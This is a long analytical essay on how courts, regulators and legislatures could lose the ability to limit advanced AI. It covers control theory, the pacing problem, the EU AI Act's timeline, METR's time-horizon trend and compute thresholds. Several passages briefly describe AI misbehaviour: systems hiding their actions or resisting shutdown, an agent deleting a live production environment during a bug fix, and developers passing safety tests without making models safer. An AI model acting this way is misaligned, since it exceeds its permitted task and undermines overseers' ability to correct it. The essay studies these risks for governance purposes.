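# Institutional loss of control: how advanced AI could outpace the bodies meant to oversee it

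## What it means for institutions to lose control of AI

Institutional loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when a society can no longer set and enforce limits on AI because its institutions fail. This can happen even while every AI system obeys its operators, if no parliament, regulator or court can restrain what those operators do. Most writing on AI safety is instead about technical loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Technical loss of control can happen even in a well-governed country.

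Suppose electricity suppliers start to use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to buy power on the wholesale market. The agents get cheap power mostly by holding back their bids until the last hour, which leaves some towns short on cold evenings. The energy regulator receives market data once a quarter, so its staff notice the pattern five months late, and then they cannot make sense of the agents' logs. The statute covers "traders", and a court spends a year deciding whether a program is one. By the time parliament amends the law, the suppliers have closed their trading desks, so a ban on the agents would leave nobody to buy the power. Any supplier could have switched off its own agent at any time, but the public had no way to make sure the heating stayed on.

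Safety engineers know from accidents in other industries that a system can produce hazards even when every component behaves as its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about people, organisations and machines, which it treats as one control structure. However, the paper works out its method only for a simple arrangement and leaves aside systems with no single controller, which is the usual situation in public oversight.

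Most existing definitions of loss of control concern the AI system itself. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys such definitions and finds that some are based on control and others on oversight, and that the meaning varies even within one sector. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define it from the developer's perspective, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer their system. By the Code's definition and that of Uuk and colleagues, the electricity agents are fully under control.

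Uuk and colleagues also graded 19 experimental studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025. They judged a technical loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limits, many of them due to artificial test settings. Evidence for an institutional loss of control has to come from the institutions' own record, because such a loss does not depend on the properties those studies looked for, such as strategic deception or the ability to self-replicate.

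### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, note that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A person who plans to win the lottery has a possible goal but no reliable way to reach it, and a person who plans to travel faster than light does not have a plausible goal.

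Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. In public oversight, the entity is roughly the public, acting through its legislature, and the system consists of agencies, inspectors, courts and the companies that comply. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of goal *g* if it has at least one system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An entity may control one goal but not another, so we can't say whether "we" are in control without specifying who "we" are and which goal is at stake. The electricity suppliers had a system that reliably bought cheap power, but the public had no system that could reliably keep every town supplied. Institutional loss of control means that the public has no system that can reliably achieve a goal of limiting AI.

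Under this definition, people can have control without commanding each machine. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing every sheep, and a society might likewise keep control of what matters to it while understanding little about how its AI models work internally. People can also lose control of their affairs without any AI gaining it.

Some critics, Chin and colleagues note, object that humans never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. Watson and Brezovec, drawing on Niklas Luhmann's systems theory, call control a fantasy because outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They recommend "attunement" instead. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, which means observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. The reply is fair, but it settles the matter largely by definition. Anyone who claims that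 institutions are losing control of AI should still say which limits those institutions could once have enforced, and for a technology this young there may have been few.

The definition is also very wide. Chin and colleagues accept that missing a train is a small loss of control, and that governments and companies suffer such losses all the time. They care about whether the entity can recover. By that standard, a regulator that misses one violation but catches the next has not lost control in a worrying sense.

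### What control requires of a regulator

Chin and colleagues name four things an entity needs to be in control, and each has a counterpart in a regulator's work.

The entity must be able to set and change its goals. For a regulator, this requires a rule that somebody with authority has adopted and a procedure for amending it. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals on the matter that divides it, though it may otherwise function as before. A rule that nobody can amend is a less obvious failure, because officials may keep enforcing it faithfully after it has stopped serving its purpose. The statute about "traders" was such a rule, and a mild example of what scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology.

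To control AI, an institution needs a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and then reads the temperature again to measure the effect. Scholars of regulation similarly describe it as setting a standard, monitoring behaviour and correcting departures from the standard. An AI regulator senses through incident reports, test results, inspections and whistleblowers, decides whether a rule has been broken and how to respond, and intervenes with an order, a fine or a ban.

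Each of the three functions can fail in its own way. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software did not classify her correctly or predict her path. An agency whose staff cannot interpret its test results is in a similar position. A regulator fails at intervention if it issues the correct order but the order takes effect after the product has spread.

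Loops of this kind can work even for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and after the bans took effect, the layer slowly began to recover. This loop could take years and still keep pace with the problem because the chemicals did not acquire new properties every few months.

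Chin and colleagues' third requirement, requisite variety, concerns that difference. The term comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. A heating system may fall short because it is too weak for a blizzard, because its thermostat takes a reading only once a year, or because it is powerful enough but someone has set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. A regulator with strong statutory powers that it never uses is also short of effective variety.

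AI increases the variety of responses that overseers need. Courts must now deal with AI-generated evidence that is easy to fabricate and hard to check. Agents add to the difficulty because they choose their own route through a task and keep producing new behaviour. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law qualitatively to agents and concludes, without claiming a proof, that a single audit is the wrong kind of instrument because it acts only once on a system that varies continuously. The paper also argues that a legal condition can steer a system only if someone can measure it, a channel senses it, a decision rule refers to it and an intervention follows from it. A statute that only requires AI to be "trustworthy" meets none of these requirements.

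Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. A government acts through ministries, agencies and private companies, each with its own aims. One ministry may try to attract AI investment while another tries to inspect the companies that invest. Companies are the harder problem, because a regulator cannot run a developer's laboratory and has to rely on incentives and penalties. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that pays a driver a bonus for delivering all of a day's parcels. The company counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address, so the driver can scan the parcels, keep them and still get the bonus. Similarly, a developer that a regulator judges by the number of safety tests it passes could find ways to pass them without making its AI safer.

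Tighter alignment narrows the range of responses available to an agency. An agency that must follow detailed instructions cannot improvise when something unexpected happens, though giving it wide discretion risks letting it drift towards its own ends or those of the industry.

The four requirements overlap, and the remedy depends on which one is judged to have failed. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in the cold, and managers launched anyway. This can be seen as a bad decision, to be remedied by improving how decisions are made. But investigators also found that pressure to fly 24 missions a year had contributed to unsafe launches. That makes it a case of misaligned goals, and better procedures would not have removed the pressure.

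### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which 96 experts wrote for the world's governments, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. In a passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then fail to supervise them, either because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque, or because people trust the systems. Competition encourages this, because companies and governments may delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with rivals.

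Researchers have studied passive loss much less than active loss. The second edition of the report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only active scenarios in its chapter on loss of control and mentions passive loss in a footnote. Uuk and colleagues also leave it out.

Institutional loss of control is closer to passive than to active loss, since neither requires an AI system to disobey, but one can occur without the other. In passive loss, people have stopped supervising what a system decides. Institutional loss can occur even when a company's engineers check every output and its directors make every decision themselves, if no public body can make them decide otherwise. Institutional failure can also make active loss far worse, if a system begins to resist its operators and no authority hears of it or has the power to order a shutdown. Passive and institutional loss coincide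 when officials delegate their own work to AI and stop checking it, which is one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger that they call institutional compromise. An organisation legitimately deploys a system, the system drifts beyond what its operators intended, and they review its work less and less because it is useful. In their example, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix but deleted the live production environment and rebuilt it, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues write that the system was working as designed, which is debatable, since presumably nobody at Amazon wanted the deletion. Because the company recovered within a day, the incident is better evidence of thin supervision than of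 lost control. Bollinger and colleagues, who drew on 14 expert interviews, acknowledged in June 2026 that they had no confirmed case of loss of control on which to test their scheme.

### Who oversees AI

Developers' own safety teams test models before and after release and can advise against releasing them. They see more than anyone else, but they answer to the company whose products they judge. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, though most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026.

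The remaining overseers are public, and the term "oversight body" refers only to them. Testing institutes examine the most capable models and report what they find. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no regulatory powers, and CAISI, the testing centre of the US Commerce Department, which became CAISSI in 2026. Regulators apply rules to particular companies and can demand information, investigate and impose penalties within the limits of their statutes. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Legislatures write the statutes, approve funding and question executives in public. Courts interpret the law and can award damages or order a company to stop, but they act only when somebody brings a case. International bodies collect evidence and broker agreements, but rely on national governments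 to carry them out.

### The steps of oversight

Before any of these bodies can limit an AI system, five things must happen. Someone must see what developers and their systems are doing. Someone must understand it well enough to distinguish dangerous behavior from merely odd behavior. A body must have the legal power to act on that knowledge. It must then use that power, which is difficult while the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Finally, the action must take effect before the situation becomes irreversible.

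These steps make up one turn of the control loop. Understanding and legal power are separate steps because different institutions often supply them. A testing institute may find and understand a problem that only a regulator has the power to act on, and the regulator may need a statute that only a legislature can pass. Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another, so a developer is free to ignore the findings of even an excellent testing institute if no regulator backs it.

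If the steps in a response run one after another, their delays add up. Oversight works only if the total time, from the first sign of a problem until an action takes effect, is shorter than the time left before the harm or the dependence becomes too hard to undo. Daily market data would have saved the electricity regulator most of its five months, but it would still have lost the year in court.

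## How far rules fall behind AI

Courts, agencies and legislatures often need years to settle a question that a new technology raises. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the standard account of this pacing problem in 2011, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind. He argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the legal institutions overseeing them were, if anything, slowing down.

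### Why law is slow

A legislature can pass only a few large bills a year, and each has to survive several votes that a minority can delay. Lawmakers therefore tend to act in bursts, often after a disaster, and then leave the subject alone for a long time. In 1986 the US Congress set rules for when police could read stored email. At the time, people downloaded their messages, so Congress treated mail left on a server for more than 180 days as abandoned and let investigators obtain it without a warrant. By 2010 millions of people kept years of private correspondence online, and the 180-day rule was still in the statute.

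Agencies can make rules without a vote in the legislature, but a US agency must publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend the result in court. Judges have struck down rules whose reasoning they found thin, and agencies have responded by compiling ever longer records before issuing a rule. Scholars call this ossification. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in 2012 that the US workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, with individual standards taking from 15 months to 19 years.

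Courts can take years to decide a case. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to prevent its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

Marchant identified two consequences. Some technologies are governed by outdated rules, as email was. Others have no meaningful oversight because existing rules don't cover them and nobody has passed new ones. An outdated rule can be worse than none, since a company that complies with it can truthfully call itself regulated.

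### Delay as a political choice

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has questioned the idea that law is in a race with technology. Most law needs no updating when a technology arrives. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat pensioners out of their savings commits fraud, just as someone using a telephone does. Bennett Moses finds that when a technology does cause legal problems, they take one of four forms. People may be able to do something new that might need its own rule. Lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies, as with the word "traders" in the electricity example. An old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may no longer serve a purpose. On this view it makes little sense to measure a single gap between "the law" and "technology", because only some rules have a problem at any moment, and the problems differ from rule to rule.

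Critics of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt, argue that governments shape a technology long before they regulate it, by paying for research, granting patents and deciding who is liable for accidents. When a legislature leaves a new technology unregulated, opponents have often defeated a proposed rule. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to ban human cloning. Congress had time to act, but the Senate passed neither bill, largely because senators disagreed over cloning embryos for research.

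Marchant's list of causes included gridlock from the start, and a rule is just as late whether politics or procedure delayed it. The distinction still matters for predicting how quickly a law will pass. If procedure is the bottleneck, a law will be slow even when most politicians want it, but if politics is the bottleneck, it will move quickly once enough of them agree. The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, gives some support to both accounts.

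| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council (the member governments) agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
| European Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiators reach a political deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Parliament and Council sign the Act | 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
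| Bans on a few practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The Act applies generally, and the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk rules apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| High-risk rules apply to AI inside products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

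Legislators spent 38 months on the EU's AI Act, which then gave companies and authorities another 25 months before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The second period was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare and authorities time to hire staff. During the first, the technology changed. The Commission's 2021 draft had no provisions on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed its position, and negotiators wrote most of the chapter on such models in 2023. A law finished in 2022 would have come sooner but largely missed the technology the EU now worries about most.

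By contrast, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The amending regulation, whose dates the robotics researcher Shaoshan Liu lists in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), came on 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first of the original rules would have taken effect. The EU had taken 38 months to pass the Act but took under eight to change it. Enough governments wanted the change, which fits the political account, and they wanted it because the standards bodies had fallen behind, which fits Marchant's.

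California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, on 7 January 2025. The governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its introduction. However, Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the legislature passed within seven months and the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took almost 23 months, and the extra year came from a disagreement about how strict the law should be.

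### How fast AI improves

Laws have dates, but AI progress has no official clock. The nearest thing to one comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its researchers assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to complete them as fast as they can. They then give AI agents the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* the probability that the agent succeeds, the curve has the form

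log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log *t*

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each model. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, that is, where log *t* = *a*/*b*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a newly hired contractor. An experienced employee would need less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a professional does in two hours. Success also varies more between tasks than "50%" suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and got mixed results on the rest.

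The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026, using 228 tasks in place of 170. From 2019 to 2025, the frontier horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and counting only those since 2024, every 89 days. The choice of tasks affects these estimates considerably. With the old set, the estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days.

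According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, could handle tasks that take a programmer about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could handle tasks that take about twelve hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. It introduced a new suite in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains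 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that exponential growth has continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

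AI scores on other tests have risen faster than METR's curve would suggest. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

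UK AISI builds simulated computer networks and measures whether a model can break into them and take control. A model first took over the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network, a hardened copy of a company's systems, without human help in every run they completed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the two results came less than eight months apart, about as long as the EU took to postpone its high-risk rules.

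### How much trust the curve deserves

METR's chart has drawn a lot of criticism, most of it about the tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived, because a computer can score them all, no other people or agents interfere, and mistakes have few consequences. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR concedes much of this. In the January suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

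Uncertainty in the human completion times affects the trend less than it affects the time horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried that uncertainty through to the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most able people, a possible bias that the analysis could not address.

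METR assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so that every tenfold increase in time adds the same difficulty. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted the relation without that assumption and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models passed through the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up after 2023. It would not explain the later growth, because beyond 30 minutes the relation is close to what METR assumed.

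### What a delay costs

A measure that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) over *T* months. Over a 24-month delay, it grows about 11-fold if *D* is 7 (about 3.4 doublings) and 64-fold if *D* is 4 (six doublings). The table applies the same calculation to the laws above.

| Delay | Growth if *D* = 7 | Growth if *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53, from bill to effect) | 3 times | 8 times |
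| 16 months (postponement of the AI Act's first high-risk rules) | 5 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 63 months (AI Act, from proposal to enforcement) | 512 times | 55,000 times |

The last figure is only a calculation, because the four-month doubling time does not hold as far back as 2021. For the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives growth of 32 times at the slower pace and about 430 times at the faster one, while Lee's figures give 180 times. A regulator cannot know in advance which pace will hold, and over two years the growth they produce differs by a factor of six.

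Because the growth is exponential, halving the time an institution takes to act reduces the growth factor over that time to its square root. At the faster pace, a measure grows 64-fold in 24 months but 8-fold in 12.

METR's time horizon measures human working time on tidy computing tasks, so a 64-fold rise in two years does not mean that AI becomes 64 times as dangerous. A model that can do a two-day programming job does not necessarily know more about pathogens than one that can do a two-hour job. Danger can also jump while the horizon rises smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over UK AISI's hardest network and the two later models always did, and nobody could have predicted the date of that change from METR's chart. The amount of harm also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are on, and how good the defences are.

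The sum also can't be used to tell whether a particular rule is out of date. As we would expect from Bennett Moses's argument, the law of fraud doesn't become more outdated when the horizon doubles. A rule that refers to a technical quantity is much more likely to become outdated.

### How a compute threshold ages

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Around 2023 they chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked that order on taking office in January 2025, before advances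 in technology had made the threshold obsolete.

The choice made sense at the time. Nicholas Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that most gains in capability then came from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Researchers had found that results improved predictably with more computation and data. Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of power, so regulators could see who was capable of them, and the burden of the rules fell on a few rich companies.

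Two trends make such a threshold outdated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Suppose both rates held from December 2023, when negotiators settled the AI Act, to August 2026, when enforcement began. A model that matched the performance of one at the threshold in 2023 would then need only about a nineteenth of the computation, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOPs, and would fall outside the presumption. The largest runs would have grown about 55-fold, so models well behind the frontier would exceed the threshold. In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule would cover both too little and too much.

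Reasoning models are a harder problem for the threshold because they shift computation from training to inference, when the model is used. A developer can have a model work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. The same trained model can therefore be mediocre with little computation at inference and excellent with a lot, while its training computation stays the same. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had brought large gains in mathematics and science, mostly without larger training runs. The leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% within the year.

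In November 2026, OpenAI released data that support this, measuring how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and scores improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Anyone who had rewritten the law in 2025 on the assumption that pretraining had stopped improving would have had to rewrite it again a year later.

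The AI Act addresses some of this. Its preamble counts all computation that enhances a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. That covers much of the new training, but not the computation done when the model is used. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold without a new statute. Caputo doubts that these powers will matter much in practice. An office with few staff needs a simple cutoff to decide which models to look at, so the threshold may matter more than its status as a presumption implies. He also notes that the Act regulates "models", whereas much of the new risk may come from agents and other systems that developers build around a model.

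### A century of progress in a decade

So far the calculation has assumed that AI keeps its present pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen to institutions if AI sped up technology in general. They imagine every discovery and political change of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later a bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

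The danger comes from technology speeding up more than people and institutions do. If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would just happen faster. But people still need to sleep, read and argue, and parliaments and courts still follow their usual calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent situation in which technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

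MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring at least a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs a tenth as much computing as the year before and the available hardware increases 2.5 times. If AI effort one day equals human effort and keeps growing at this rate, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in the next year, from 1 + 1 units to 1.04 + 25. They expect mathematics, computer science and other fields that advance by reasoning or simulation to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, to speed up least.

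The argument has to assume that AI effort reaches parity with human effort, that the trends then continue, and that more thinking turns into more technology without too much waste. The best evidence on the first link comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the outcome: Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next, better AI.)

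Outsiders have to take much of that on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also stresses that much of the material could be interpreted in several ways. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even at face value, the finding covers only one company and one field. It is also a twofold speedup, which would shorten the missile crisis to six and a half days, while the thought experiment assumes a tenfold one.

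### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to do so, as those did. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and then firms have to reorganise their work around it. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for almost forty years, until owners had redesigned buildings and workflows to suit them. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes settings. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

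If this is right, most oversight doesn't need to keep pace with METR's curve. A health regulator has to keep pace with what hospitals do, which changes slowly. A law that takes five years to make may then be tolerable, and hurrying it could be worse, since lawmakers would be writing rules for uses of AI that do not yet exist.

Data from inside AI companies give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with the work that researchers at OpenAI and Google hand to AI. At an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those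 extrapolations predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on these tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run pace, and it was measured on real work, at a company where people still do much of that work themselves. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

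Adoption inside OpenAI was fast. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. These researchers are probably the keenest adopters in the world, and their employer makes the product, so their usage is poor evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. It is good evidence about AI development, where the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly apply, because a developer that improves its models with its own agents doesn't have to wait for anybody else to reorganise.

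Misuse is the other weak spot in the argument. A hospital's caution about buying AI does not slow a criminal who wants to break into its systems, and one competent attacker with a capable model may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders get the same tools and can find the security flaws first. That works only if organisations patch the flaws in time, and the slow adoption of technology that the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on could also delay patching.

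The evidence up to December 2026 does not fully support either essay. Nobody has shown anything close to a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, and a timetable of years may be fast enough for rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine. But for rules on developers of frontier models, the technology changes between one stage of the legislative process and the next.

### Splitting the delay into parts

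Liu's essay, the source for the AI Act's revised dates, applies the pacing problem to robots that run on general AI models. It divides governance lag into three parts, which helps locate a delay as well as measure its length. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where machines are at work and what they change. Institutional lag is the time from a confirmed signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the workers and regions that lose out. These lags often occur in sequence, but not always, since workers can lose income even when officials see exactly what is going on.

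Liu measures the delay until an enforceable obligation changes, a formal review opens, or money or other support arrives. Public statements and early consultations do not count as responses. He also wants to know what share of deployments officials can see, because an agency may respond promptly to the few cases that reach it and miss the rest.

Liu acknowledges that the scheme is a proposal without data behind it. Most robots that run on general models are still in research, pilot projects or early sales, and they need capital, safety certification and fitting to each site before they can spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the lag in observing these changes is already easy to show. Official statistics record 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024, but not which of those robots run on general models or which tasks they have taken over.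 In a warehouse where machines now carry the goods and people still pick and pack them, every worker keeps the same job title. The change may first affect hours and wages, and employment figures will not show it until somebody loses a job.

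## What overseers can and cannot see

A public body cannot see inside an AI company for itself, so it relies on what the developer publishes, what the developer hands over for testing, and what customers or journalists happen to notice later. At every stage before information reaches the regulator, someone chooses what to pass on, and at most stages that person works for the developer.

### From the laboratory to the regulator

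The developer decides what to measure and how to count the results. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model refused some requests because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous ones. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI scored refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) accepts this as a defensible choice about which error to risk, but objects that it reads as a technical method when it is a value judgment. Another developer could score refusals as failures and publish a more reassuring figure from the same answers.

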